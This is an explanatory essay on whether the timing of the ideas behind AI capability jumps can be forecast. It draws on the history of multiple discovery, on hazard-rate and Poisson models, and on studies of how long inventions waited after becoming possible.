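# How Predictable Is the Timing of the Insights Behind AI Capability Jumps?

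## What it means to predict when an idea will come

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve mainly when developers give them more computing power and data, or when researchers think of better ways to build and train them. Some of the field's best-known advances came from new ideas, such as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind nearly all of today's chatbots. People who plan for the effects of AI would like to know when the next such idea will come. Part of the evidence comes from sociologists and historians, who were asking much the same question about inventions before electronic computers existed.

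Increases in computing power are fairly easy to predict. Stargate, a $500 billion project of the AI developer OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment firm SoftBank, has seven data-centre sites in the United States. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts their planned capacity at over 9 gigawatts, about the peak demand of New York City. That would run the equivalent of 20 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, or as much AI computing power as the whole world had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects five of the seven sites to be complete in the last quarter of 2028. It can predict the quarter because satellite images and public permits show how far along each building is, as its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains.

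These forecasts go wrong too. In April 2026 Epoch AI halved its estimate of the capacity already running at the Texas flagship site, and OpenAI had recently dropped a planned expansion there. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) defended their firm's forecast of 43 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027 against an investor who expected about 25. But the two forecasts differ by less than a factor of two, and both are for a specific year.

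Planned spending is also visible in advance. Five large technology companies have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). Not all of it is for data centres, but some of the leases run for thirty years. A company can hire researchers and give them chips, but no contract can specify what they will discover or in which quarter.

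### Insights and jumps

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training means running the network on examples and gradually adjusting those numbers so that its output improves. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a reward when the result is good, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned it.

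A conceptual insight is a new idea about how to build or train AI systems, as distinct from more computing power, more data or routine tuning. Doubling the number of chips is not an insight, nor is trying forty settings for how fast a network learns and keeping the best one. Many cases are harder to classify. Suppose an engineer finds that changing one line of code lets much deeper networks train without trouble. That would look like tuning at first, and people would call it an insight only after every other laboratory had copied it.

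People call an idea an insight partly because it succeeded, so a count of insights will leave out ideas that looked just as good and led nowhere. Other ideas do very little until someone runs them with enough computing power, and then it is hard to tell whether the improvement came from the idea or the hardware.

A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger than expected from the earlier trend. What counts as clearly larger depends on which test is plotted and how far back the trend goes. Insights and jumps don't always occur together. A new training method might cut a developer's costs by a tenth without showing up on any graph of capabilities. A company might also produce a jump without any new idea by suddenly spending twenty times as much on training.

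### That, what, when and who

Someone who claims to have seen a breakthrough coming may have predicted *that* an insight would come, *what* it would be, *when* it would come, or *who* would find it. Being good at one of these kinds of prediction helps with the others much less than one might hope.

Predicting that something new will turn up is easy. Thomas Kuhn (1962), in the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, points out that normal research has repeatedly produced surprises even though it does not aim at novelty. A bet that a busy field will yield some important idea within twenty years is therefore safe, but almost useless to a planner. It would have been a good bet about physics in October 1895, but it would not have led anyone to X-rays, which Wilhelm Roentgen came upon the next month because a screen glowed when it should not have. In Kuhn's account, nobody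 could have derived X-rays from the theories physicists then accepted, although those theories did not rule them out.

People sometimes know what is missing without knowing when it will be found. Chemists of Roentgen's day were looking for new elements to fill the empty places in the periodic table, and Kuhn writes that finding one was a matter for congratulation, not surprise. The search for longitude at sea shows how long the wait can be. Seventeenth-century navigators badly needed a method, and astronomers had good reason to think the Moon's motion could supply one. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on a University of Turku blog, uses this case to argue that urgency alone does not solve a hard problem. A Newtonian treatment of the Moon had to wait for Newton's mechanics, and even then the accuracy of astronomical measurements limited it. The essay concludes more generally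 that a finding may be possible according to the best theories and still arrive much later than people expected.

There is also a logical limit on predicting what an insight will be, because anyone who could describe it completely would already have it. A forecaster can give only a partial description, such as "a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples". That description can be correct without saying how the method works.

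A forecaster can predict when an idea will come without knowing what it will be. If a field has produced a major idea about every five years for half a century, the forecaster can use that rate to put a reasonable probability on another one arriving in the next five years.

Predicting who will make an advance is different from predicting when. Training large models is so expensive that a short list of companies probably covers most of the candidates for first making a new idea work at full scale, but that list doesn't help predict the year. With oxygen, by contrast, a well-informed observer might have guessed the decade of discovery but would have found it harder to choose in advance between a Swedish apothecary (Carl Scheele), an English clergyman (Joseph Priestley) and Antoine Lavoisier in France. In Kuhn's telling, the study of gases had prepared the discovery so thoroughly that several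 chemists of the early 1770s must have had enriched air in a vessel without knowing it.

### Genius, or ideas in the air

Two old accounts of discovery lead to different expectations about timing. On the heroic account, basic advances come from rare individuals, so the date of an idea depends on when the right person is born, what she reads and whether she happens to take up the problem. A forecaster has little to work with. On the environmental account, the individuals are replaceable. Knowledge and tools build up until an idea is in the air, meaning that its prerequisites are widely known and several competent people could soon find it. A forecaster who could see those prerequisites developing could then roughly estimate the date.

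The main evidence for the environmental account is the multiple, a discovery that two or more people or teams make independently. A discovery that only one person or team makes is a singleton. Others had already compiled long lists of multiples when the sociologist Robert Merton built a theory on them. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) takes multiples as a sign that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators attend to the problem. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a stronger claim he made in 1961, that all discoveries are in principle multiples and that singletons are the cases that need a special explanation. The essay mentions Henry Cavendish, much of whose work remained unknown after his death, though other people made the same discoveries anyway.

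That is a strong claim, and it is hard to test. When a discovery is a singleton, we can't tell from that alone whether others would have made it soon if they hadn't stopped looking once it was published, or whether nobody else would have found it for fifty years.

The claim that a discovery was inevitable helps less with predicting its date than it first appears. Merton counts as multiples both near-simultaneous discoveries and cases in which the second finder came years after the first. Both are used to support inevitability, but only the near-simultaneous ones help a forecaster predict timing. Two people finding the same thing within months is some evidence that the discovery was likely to come within a narrow period. If the second finder came forty years later, the idea was within reach all that time and people kept missing it.

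Merton also pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. So nobody can say how many scientists, of what ability, it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. He was writing about research funding, and he warned that if funders cut "duplicate" grants until only one team is left on a problem, the discovery may stop being inevitable, at least for some years.

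He also thought the quarrel between the two accounts was partly false. In his view, a scientific genius is someone whose discoveries others would eventually have made, though it would have taken many of them. On this view, genius changes when an idea arrives but has little effect on its content, so geniuses can be ignored only by someone who doesn't need to predict the timing.

### The hazard rate

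The two accounts are easier to compare with a little arithmetic. The hazard rate of an idea is the chance that, if nobody has found it yet, somebody will find it in the next year. Call it h, and suppose that it is the same every year. The idea gets through one year unfound with probability 1 − h. To remain unfound for t years it has to get through t times in a row, so the chance that it is still unfound after t years is

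(1 − h)^t

Take h = 0.1, a one-in-ten chance each year. After five years the chance that the idea is still unfound is 59%, and after ten years it is 35%. The odds pass the halfway mark during the seventh year. But there is a 10% chance that someone finds the idea in the very first year, and about a 5% chance that nobody has found it after twenty-eight. A forecaster who somehow knew the hazard rate exactly would still have to give a range of decades. Nor is the idea ever "due". With a constant h, ten empty years leave the chance for the eleventh at 10%. (In practice nobody knows h, and ten empty years are some reason to think it was lower than people supposed.)

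Real hazard rates change over time, and the two accounts are different guesses about how. If discovery depends on rare individuals, the rate stays low and varies with who is working on what. If it depends on prerequisites, the rate is close to zero while something essential is missing and then rises steeply. If it rises to 0.5 a year, the chance that the idea stays undiscovered for another four years is only about 6%, so predicting when the idea will come is mostly a matter of predicting when its prerequisites will be in place.

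This could make a large difference for AI, because one common prerequisite is computing power, which people can measure in advance. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If an idea needed ten times today's total before anyone could make it work, and growth continued at that pace, the wait would be about two years. But forecasters don't know the threshold in advance, and they can't be sure that hardware is the only thing missing.

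The hazard rate also depends on how many people are looking, which is Merton's point about grants in another form. If each team independently has a 2% chance per year of finding some idea, a single team has an 18% chance of finding it within ten years. With thirty teams, the chance that at least one finds it in that time is above 99%. The idea is equally hard in both cases, so whether it looks like a stroke of genius or a discovery that was bound to happen soon depends here on the number of teams.

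### Four dates for one idea

Predicting when an idea will come assumes that it arrives on a definite date, which Kuhn gives good reasons to doubt. In 1774 Priestley collected the gas now called oxygen and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided that it was a purer sort of common air, and Lavoisier reported something similar. By 1777 Lavoisier had concluded that it was a distinct gas, one of the two main parts of the atmosphere, though he still held beliefs about it that later chemists rejected. Kuhn accepts that oxygen was discovered no earlier than 1774 and no later than 1777 or shortly after. He argues that any more exact date is arbitrary, because a discovery involves recognising both that something is there and what it is.

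For AI ideas, four dates do most of the work:

1. when the idea's prerequisites were in place;
2. when someone first stated it;
3. when someone first showed convincingly that it worked;
4. when it came into wide use.

A forecast of when an idea will come means little until the forecaster chooses one of these events. For X-rays, the first statement and the first demonstration came within the same seven weeks, between 8 November and 28 December 1895. For other ideas, the gap is much longer. Merton notes that scientists have often published new ideas that went unnoticed until someone else found them again. He thought multiple discoveries were useful partly because an idea that several people announce is more likely to be noticed. Someone who watches journals for early signs cares most about the date of first statement. The date of the first convincing demonstration matters far more to someone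 worried about a sudden change in what AI systems can do, because an idea that sits unread in a conference volume is harmless.

The least reliable date is the one when the prerequisites were in place. Historians choose it after the discovery, and they can easily pick one that makes the discovery look prompt. By the 1890s many European laboratories had the same sort of cathode-ray equipment as Roentgen, and Kuhn infers that some of them must have been producing X-rays for some time without knowing it. At least one other investigator had seen the glow that led Roentgen to X-rays, but discovered nothing from it. The apparatus was therefore in place years before Roentgen's discovery in 1895, but Kuhn's reading of the discovery of oxygen suggests that apparatus may not be enough. Lavoisier had been convinced since 1772 that something was wrong with the accepted theory of burning, and Kuhn thinks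 this helped him see in Priestley's gas what Priestley never did.

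## Historical lists: inventions made more than once and inventions made late

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas compiled the best-known list of multiples in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), collecting 148 from histories of science, mathematics and engineering. The list includes famous cases, such as calculus (Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz) and natural selection (Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace), and smaller ones, such as the decimal point, which has four inventors between 1592 and 1617. Ogburn and Thomas thought such inventions inevitable, as Merton did after them. They also thought that nobody could know of an invention in advance, which matters at least as much to a forecaster.

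The dates in the list give a rough idea of how closely multiples cluster. Of the first sixteen entries, nearly all from astronomy, ten have the same year for every discoverer. Four people reported sunspots in 1611, for example, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier both calculated where to look for Neptune in 1845. In four others, the first and last discoverers are at least eighteen years apart. Immanuel Kant proposed in 1755 that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, and Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed the same idea in 1796. Discoveries in astronomy may cluster more than those in most sciences, since astronomers all look at the same sky and tend to get better telescopes at about the same time. Further down, the list includes a principle of hydrostatics discovered by Archimedes and again some eighteen centuries later by the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin.

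By 1961 Merton had catalogued about 260 cases of multiple discovery. He noted that the theory of multiples was itself a multiple. Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels, Albert Einstein and many others had each noticed the pattern and drawn much the same conclusion. Francis Galton had too. His *English Men of Science* (1874) describes vague ideas that "float in conversation and literature" until a quicker mind sees them clearly.

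The economist Matt Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists like these prove that several people can have the same idea but not how often this happens, because nobody compiled them by checking every discovery. If the histories behind the list had described 10,000 discoveries, the 148 multiples that Ogburn and Thomas listed would be about 1.5% of the total. The multiples that get into histories are probably not typical either, because people who claim the same discovery often quarrel about it, and their quarrels leave letters and lawsuits for historians to find.

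Merton thought most singletons would have become multiples if somebody hadn't published first. One of his more plausible arguments, according to the historian John Hedley Brooke, is that scientists care a great deal about being first, so they evidently believe that somebody else is about to get there. This is decent evidence about problems that many people are racing to solve, but much weaker evidence about an idea that nobody knew to look for, because there is no race to observe.

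### Starting from the inventions

Brian Potter avoided part of Clancy's objection in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) by choosing the inventions first and then looking for rival inventors. He started from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, whose editors try to include only those with a profound and lasting effect. He kept the ones from 1800 to 1970, about 190 in all, because the records of earlier inventions have more gaps and historians have had less time to study later ones.

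Potter used three grades of multiple. In the weakest, somebody else had only described the invention. The description had to include a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, so merely wishing for the invention didn't count. For example, Bell Labs went to patent the transistor in 1948, but the physicist Julius Lilienfeld had filed a patent on a similar device in 1926. His patent counts even though he almost certainly couldn't have built the device with the materials of his day. In the middle grade, somebody else had seriously tried and failed, again with roughly the right approach. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, the method with which Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded. In the strongest grade, somebody else had succeeded or nearly succeeded, as with the jet engines that Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle developed independently in the 1930s.

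Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55%) had some parallel effort and 72 (38%) had a parallel success or near-success. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries, none of whom knew of the others. Potter found no rival for the other 85 inventions, which is a lot of apparent singletons given the theory that singletons are exceptions. Merton would have counted some of these as multiples cut short.

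Deciding who had worked independently took a lot of judgement. Thomas Hancock began work on vulcanising rubber only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber, and Peter Durand apparently just took out an English patent on Nicolas Appert's method of preserving food. Potter tried to exclude copies like these, but other cases are less clear. Werner von Siemens had access to a publication about Fyodor Pirotsky's electric tram, and nobody seems to know whether he took the idea from it. Potter generally believed historians who called two efforts independent, so some of his multiples may be copies.

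Two people can also make the same discovery independently of each other and still depend on the same third person. *Progression of the Inevitable* points out that Darwin and Wallace both found natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus's book on population. Neither copied the other, but we can't be sure that either would have found it without Malthus. Watching for shared sources like this may not help a forecaster much, because plenty of people read Malthus without discovering natural selection.

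Potter's percentages are far above the 2–3% that Clancy tentatively gives for simultaneous discoveries in science. Potter suspects the difference is mostly because he chose important inventions, and important problems attract many inventors. For instance, when miners' lamps were setting off explosions, many people came up with ideas for a safer lamp. They all had the same materials and techniques, so their solutions tended to be alike.

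If that is right, an idea whose importance nobody sees until later should attract fewer people and be easier to miss. Clancy worries about such ideas. Potter replies that his list includes some of them, such as electrical induction, and that the overall rate is still high. He admits this is weak evidence, because he did not count those inventions separately from the ones people had been seeking.

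He also found that multiples were about as common in the mid-twentieth century as in the early nineteenth. This is a little odd, because far more people were inventing things by 1970, and more searchers ought to mean more multiples. Perhaps faster news offset this, because rivals heard of a success sooner and stopped.

A high rate of multiples doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted the dates. Between 1786 and 1831, when Cyrus McCormick first operated his mechanical reaper, people in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts to build one. Someone who predicted in 1786 that a reaper would succeed within ten years would have been wrong by about three decades. The electric telegraph took a long time too. Francisco Salvá proposed one that ran on a battery in 1804, and Samuel Morse began his own work in 1832, apparently without having heard of Salvá or the others who had tried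 since.

### One discovery or several

Anyone who counts multiples assumes that the different people found the same thing. Historians have argued about this most over the conservation of energy, the principle that energy can change form but its total stays the same. In a 1959 paper, Kuhn discussed twelve people who had each arrived at some part of it. Kipnis says the paper treats their work as a simultaneous discovery made between 1830 and 1850. But Kuhn had doubts about that description. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) quotes a passage in which he wrote that we really see the "rapid and often disorderly emergence of the experimental and conceptual elements" that others soon combined into the theory.

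The number of people credited with discovering the conservation of energy depends on how much of the final theory a historian requires. Ogburn and Thomas list five, Kuhn lists twelve, and *Kuhn Revisited*, a conference paper from July 2026, lists twenty and gives a different account of what set them thinking. Galton had already written that the idea had "unnumbered roots". Bowler and Morus (2020) add that some of the supposed discoverers doubted whether energy, or its conservation, existed in nature.

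If Kuhn is right, the parts of this discovery arrived over about twenty years, so, like the discovery of oxygen, it has no single date. Parts that appear one at a time could give a forecaster more notice than a finished theory would, but people in 1835 did not know what these were parts of.

In mathematics it is easier to tell whether two people found the same thing, because a theorem has an exact statement. Mathematics still has many multiples, which are results that more than one person found independently. Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland and Takakazu Seki in Japan both found the sequence now called the Bernoulli numbers. Seki's work was published in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713, both after their deaths. Whitty also describes multiples that followed from an earlier "unlocking idea", which brought a result within reach of several people. His examples are useful here because the unlocking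 idea and the later result both have dates.

| Unlocking result | What followed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Bernhard Riemann's 1859 paper on prime numbers | Two proofs of the prime number theorem, 1896 | 37 years |
| A partial result by Marvin Marcus and Morris Newman, about 1960 | Two proofs of van der Waerden's conjecture, about 1980 | about 20 years |
| Peter Kleidman's classification theorem, 1987 | Three proofs of a property of Moufang loops, about 2003 | about 16 years |
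| A breakthrough on gaps between primes, 2005 | Advances by Yitang Zhang and James Maynard, 2013 | 8 years |

In every case the result that made the discovery possible was public and at least two people then used it independently, yet the longest wait was more than four times the shortest. These are only four examples, and Whitty did not choose them as a sample. But they show that the timing of a discovery can be hard to predict even when its prerequisite is known, and even in a field where nobody has to wait for better materials or raise money for a factory.

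Some results also appear long before anyone has a use for them. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups, the objects mathematicians use to study symmetry. Most of it was already in a book Camille Jordan had published in 1870. Whitty reports a suggestion by the mathematician Peter Cameron that nobody had pursued Jordan's result because it was of little use until a much larger classification of groups appeared.

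### How long inventions wait

The economist Alex Tabarrok calls ideas "behind their time" if people could have had them much earlier than they did. He raised the subject in 2010, giving as examples experimental economics, randomised clinical trials and view morphing (the film effect better known as "bullet time"), and returned to it in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). These ideas are a problem for forecasters because they went undiscovered even when every prerequisite was ready.

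An invention can seem to have come late when it didn't. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology at The Roots of Progress, argues in *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”* that to show an invention was late, you have to examine every part, material and manufacturing process and rule each of them out as the cause of the delay. According to one analysis he cites, James Watt's steam engine had about a quarter of a million times as much torque as the small ball, spun by escaping steam, that Hero of Alexandria described. Hero's device is the reason people sometimes say that the ancient world had the steam engine. Crawford himself had described an early ancestor of the bicycle as only wood and iron before a reader told him that it reportedly had brass ball bearings, a much newer technology.

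Doing that by hand for a large number of inventions would take years. In May 2026 Potter had Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, estimate the earliest date at which each of 166 inventions was plausible and the earliest at which it would have been straightforward. The straightforward date fell within 50 years of the actual one for 90% of the inventions, and within 10 years for 75% of those made after 1900. Tabarrok concludes from the study that people usually invent useful things quite soon after they become possible.

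For example, a powered aeroplane needs an engine that produces a lot of power for its weight, and no such engine existed until about 1880. Allowing some years to build a machine around it, the earliest feasible date for powered flight is the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about fifteen years later. Tabarrok calls that only just behind the earliest date. It is a short delay compared with the whole history of technology, but it would be a large error in a forecast about AI.

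We can convert Potter's gaps roughly into hazard rates by treating them as waiting times. If 75% of inventions arrive within ten years of becoming straightforward, the chance of arrival is about 13% a year (0.87^10 ≈ 0.25), and half arrive within five years. For the full sample, 90% arriving within fifty years implies a rate of about 4.5% a year, with half arriving within fifteen years. These estimates are crude, because the rate surely differs between inventions, and a few may have arrived before the date Claude gave for their becoming straightforward. Still, a rate of 13% a year suggests that these inventions did not usually have to wait for a rare genius.

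Potter put his prompt and Claude's full answer for each invention on GitHub, so readers can check any date against the historical evidence. This makes factual mistakes easier to find but helps less with hindsight. Claude's training data already contained the real date of each famous invention, along with histories that present it as the natural next step after whatever came just before. Both would tend to pull the estimates towards the real dates and make the waits look shorter than they were.

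Hindsight also affects the choice of prerequisites. We know that the aeroplane needed a light engine because the people who succeeded had one, but somebody trying to predict flight in 1870 could as reasonably have watched for better steam engines or lighter gas bags. The study also can include only inventions that people have made. It has to leave out anything that was possible in 1900 but that nobody has thought of yet, although that delay is already more than a century. So the true share of very long waits is probably higher than Potter's figures suggest, and nobody can measure by how much.

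Hindsight can also make an invention seem possible earlier than it was, as Crawford's ball bearings show. Once everybody knows how a thing works, it looks simple, and a model estimating the date might easily leave out some dull but necessary part.

Some inventions still look very late. From Potter's results, Tabarrok picks out the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, followed closely by the Jacquard loom (which wove patterns by following punched cards) and canning. He asks whether they have anything in common but does not answer. One possibility is that several of the late ideas did not need a new machine. A stethoscope could be little more than a wooden tube, and a randomised trial mainly needs patients and a way of tossing a coin. Inventors who are waiting for a part know to try once it arrives, but they have no such signal when only the idea is missing. With so few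 examples this is a guess, but it matters for AI, where some insights needed more computing power before they would work and others may not have needed anything new.

Crawford now finds late inventions less surprising. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* he argues that inventors need time to get the idea, find money and make mistakes. He therefore thinks it normal for a recent invention to take many years after it becomes possible, for one in the eighteenth or nineteenth century to take several decades, and for earlier ones to take centuries. He expects shorter waits when more people do research, communication is faster and the market is larger. He no longer finds the bicycle surprising and could not immediately think of any gap that his account fails to explain. One of his readers replied that an account which can explain any delay by social conditions is hard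 to falsify. It is also hard to use for forecasting, because its estimates are little more precise than "many years".

Such an account can leave an invention's timing uncertain by decades, as it does for the electronic computer. Crawford is confident that nobody could have built a practical one before the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907. The first, ENIAC, was completed in 1945. The Second World War spurred its builders on, and it multiplied more than 2,000 times faster than the electromechanical Harvard Mark I. Crawford thinks engineers may also have had to wait for more reliable tubes. But he allows that only a key insight may have been missing after 1907, in which case it took up to 38 years to arrive.

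### Discoveries that nobody else was near

In April 2024 a contributor to the web forum LessWrong complained that there were long lists of multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one person, but none of discoveries that nobody else was anywhere close to making. The discussion that followed, *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, began with four candidates: Claude Shannon's theory of information, Einstein's special relativity, penicillin, and Louis Pasteur's work on germs as a cause of disease. The argument for each is that it came after a long gap. Harry Nyquist had done the closest earlier work to Shannon's about twenty years before, and nobody seemed to have come much closer since. Microscopes had existed for two centuries before Pasteur.

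Tabarrok might call the same discoveries behind their time. If the tools were ready for two hundred years before one man used them properly, we can admire him for being ahead of everyone else or ask why nobody did it sooner. The stethoscope appears in both discussions. One contributor to the LessWrong thread suggested that doctors could have invented it thousands of years earlier. René Laennec invented it in 1816, partly because he had seen children playing with sticks and partly because he was embarrassed to put his ear to a woman's chest. It is hard to imagine a forecast that would have anticipated either reason.

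But a long gap before a discovery doesn't mean that the world would have waited much longer without its discoverer. Einstein wrote that special relativity was ripe for discovery in 1905. Another contributor suspected that the quick acceptance of Shannon's and Einstein's work showed that their fields were ready for it, and that any close rivals never got the chance to publish. The same person pointed out that a singleton (a discovery made only once) is hard to verify unless people neglect it for a long time.

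In 1866, Gregor Mendel published the basic rules by which plants pass on their traits, but other scientists ignored them for 34 years. Ogburn and Thomas list three people who rediscovered them in 1900: Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak. Until then, Mendel had looked like a genius whom nobody could replace. If each of the three rediscoveries were equally likely to fall in any of those 34 years, the chance that all three would fall in the same year is 1 in 34 × 34, or less than one in a thousand. It seems more likely that the hazard rate was very low in the 1860s and had risen steeply by 1900.

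Without Mendel, genetics would probably have begun at about the same time, as the contributor who raised his case also noticed. Anyone who read and understood his paper in 1866 would have known what was coming but could still have been wrong about the date by a third of a century.

We know about Mendel, though, only because other people eventually found the same rules. Scientific American's *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full* warns that stories of neglected ideas that eventually triumph reflect a selection bias. An equally good idea from 1866 that nobody has had since would be the best counterexample to Merton, but it would not appear in any catalogue.

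Goodyear's vulcanised rubber, another nominee on LessWrong, holds up fairly well as a singleton, since Hancock, the rival whom Potter mentions, started from Goodyear's own product. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift does not, because several other people proposed something similar in the early twentieth century. They did so even though most geologists found the idea absurd, and Philip Ball (2016) grants that it seems unlikely that anyone else would have thought of it in Wegener's day. The close fit between the coasts of Africa and South America was on every world map. Geologists did not accept the theory until the 1960s, after the discovery that new ocean floor forms at undersea ridges and spreads outwards. Anyone who took the independent proposals as a sign that geology was about to change would have been decades too early.

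## Statistical evidence: chance, scoops and the rate of independent rediscovery

Merton took a multiple as a sign that the discovery would have come anyway. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, described how luck alone can produce plenty of multiples. If 1,000 blindfolded people reach up at the same moment into a tree with 1,000 apples, and each grabs one at random, some apples will end up with several hands on them and others with none.

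Any one person misses a particular apple with probability 0.999. All 1,000 people miss it with probability 0.999^1000, or about 0.368, so about 368 apples stay on the tree. A similar calculation gives another 368 apples with exactly one hand on them, which leaves 264 with two or more. These numbers closely follow the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when it has many independent chances to happen and each chance is small. If the average number of hands per apple is m, the share of apples with exactly k hands on them is

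e^(−m) × m^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. In Price's example m is 1.

If the apples are ideas and the hands are discoverers, a historian would know only about the 632 apples that somebody grabbed. Of these, 264, or 42%, had more than one discoverer, which is close to the 38% of inventions for which Potter found a parallel success or near-success. The historian might well conclude that these discoveries were bound to happen, even though the other 368 apples were equally good and were missed only by chance.

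Merton could fairly reply that people will come back tomorrow. If the same thousand people reach again, this time only for the 368 apples that remain, they will leave about 24. So nearly every apple is picked in the end, even though chance decides everything. But chance makes it unpredictable when a particular apple will be picked, and someone waiting for it learns very little from the fact that other apples had several people reaching for them.

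In *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his own papers, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reports that in 1978 he found that a Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in how many discoverers each multiple has, both in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that many possible discoveries never get made, and that progress is therefore "to a large measure indeterminate". He also thought that historians had probably missed many multiples, especially those with only two or three discoverers. The heroic account did no better, because luck seemed to matter too much for either theory.

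A year later Simonton compared three explanations of multiples: the spirit of the times, genius and chance. He used data on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to check whether eminent people took part in more multiples and whether they tended to come first. Chance fit the data best, followed by the spirit of the times.

Nobody can count the discoveries that were missed, though, so the figure of 368 comes from extending a curve fitted to the discoveries people did make. A different model might fit those discoveries just as well and give a very different number of missed ones.

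### When some ideas are easier to find

Price's apples are all equally easy to grab, and ideas are not. Suppose the tree has 100 large red apples and 900 small green ones, and people can see a little through their blindfolds. Each red apple attracts 5.5 hands on average and each green one only 0.5. There are still 1,000 hands and 1,000 apples, but the expected results change a good deal:

| Hands on the apple | All apples alike | 100 red and 900 green |
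|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | 546 |
| One | 368 | 275 |
| Two to five | 264 | 131 |
| Six or more | fewer than 1 | 47 |

The right-hand column has a long tail: very high counts are rare, but far more common than in a Poisson distribution with the same average. History seems to contain such cases. If all ideas were alike and attracted one discoverer on average, only about one invention in 7,600 would have seven or more discoverers. Stainless steel, one of only 190 inventions Potter looked at, had seven.

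*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found a long tail in all four sets of multiples it examined. Two are historical lists, Merton's with 264 cases and a later one by Simonton with 1,434. The third has 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit the protein structures they have worked out. The fourth has 624 cases taken from the citations of journal articles published between 1900 and 2020. This need not contradict Simonton's result, because a Poisson curve can match the many discoveries with two or three discoverers and still miss the few with six or more.

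Li and colleagues reject the chance model but keep Merton's conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. In the apple example, making the apples unequal leaves almost no red ones on the tree but raises the total left behind from 368 to 546. This suggests the narrower conclusion that a long tail is good evidence that somebody will find the most attractive ideas, while the others are more likely to be missed. Li and colleagues also think that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen, which leaves the question of timing open.

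### Did they find the same thing?

The citation data would be the most useful of the four sets, because nobody had to choose the cases by fame. They depend on a measure called the disruption index. For any paper, count the later papers that cite it but none of its references (call this number A), those that cite both it and its references (B), and those that cite only its references (C). The index is

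D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

D is near 1 when later papers cite the new paper but not the work it built on. It is negative when most of them cite both. If 80 later papers cite only the new one, 20 cite both and 100 cite only the older work, D is (80 − 20)/200, or 0.3.

Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2. They identified the most-cited reference in each paper and treated papers that shared it as multiples, reasoning that these papers had all replaced the same older work. This reasoning fits Alan Turing and Alonzo Church well. Both started from Kurt Gödel's work, and in 1936 and 1937 they published different versions of the same basic result about the limits of computation.

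It fits other cases badly. Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper, a founding work of chaos theory, has a D of 0.86. Its most-cited reference is Lord Rayleigh's 1916 paper on the currents in a layer of fluid heated from below. Another author could have replaced Rayleigh's account of those currents without discovering anything about chaos.

As a check, Li and colleagues sorted papers into 292 fields, such as molecular biology. A highly disruptive paper and its most-cited reference shared a field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for papers paired at random. But two papers in molecular biology can easily be about different discoveries, and the other 38% of pairs did not even share a field.

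Sharing a reference doesn't make two papers independent. Li and colleagues count the double-helix structure of DNA as a multiple discovery because Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed it independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data before they built their model.

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, point out a worse problem, which arises when two discoverers cite each other. Later authors usually cite both discoverers, and each of those later papers then counts towards B because it cites both a discovery paper and one of that paper's references. In November 1974 teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle, the J/psi meson, and cited each other in the same issue of a journal. Those two citations lowered their papers'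 scores from 0.085 and 0.80 to −0.11 and −0.64. The index therefore misses some of the clearest multiples in physics, and a cut at 0.2 would exclude both of these papers.

The cut would also exclude many other important papers. Prize-winning papers by Nobel laureates average only 0.1. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer scores 0.03, even though it was among the ten breakthroughs scientists recommended most often in a survey that Li and colleagues used. The paper would not have been in the database anyway, because the database covers only journal articles and the paper, like much AI research, appeared at a conference.

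Kim and colleagues built a measure that handles such twins better. They trained a program on chains of citations to place every paper at two points on a map, one for the work it drew on and one for the work that later drew on it. If a paper's two points are far apart, it changed the direction of its field. If two papers have nearly the same second point, later scientists used them in much the same way, so they may contain the same discovery.

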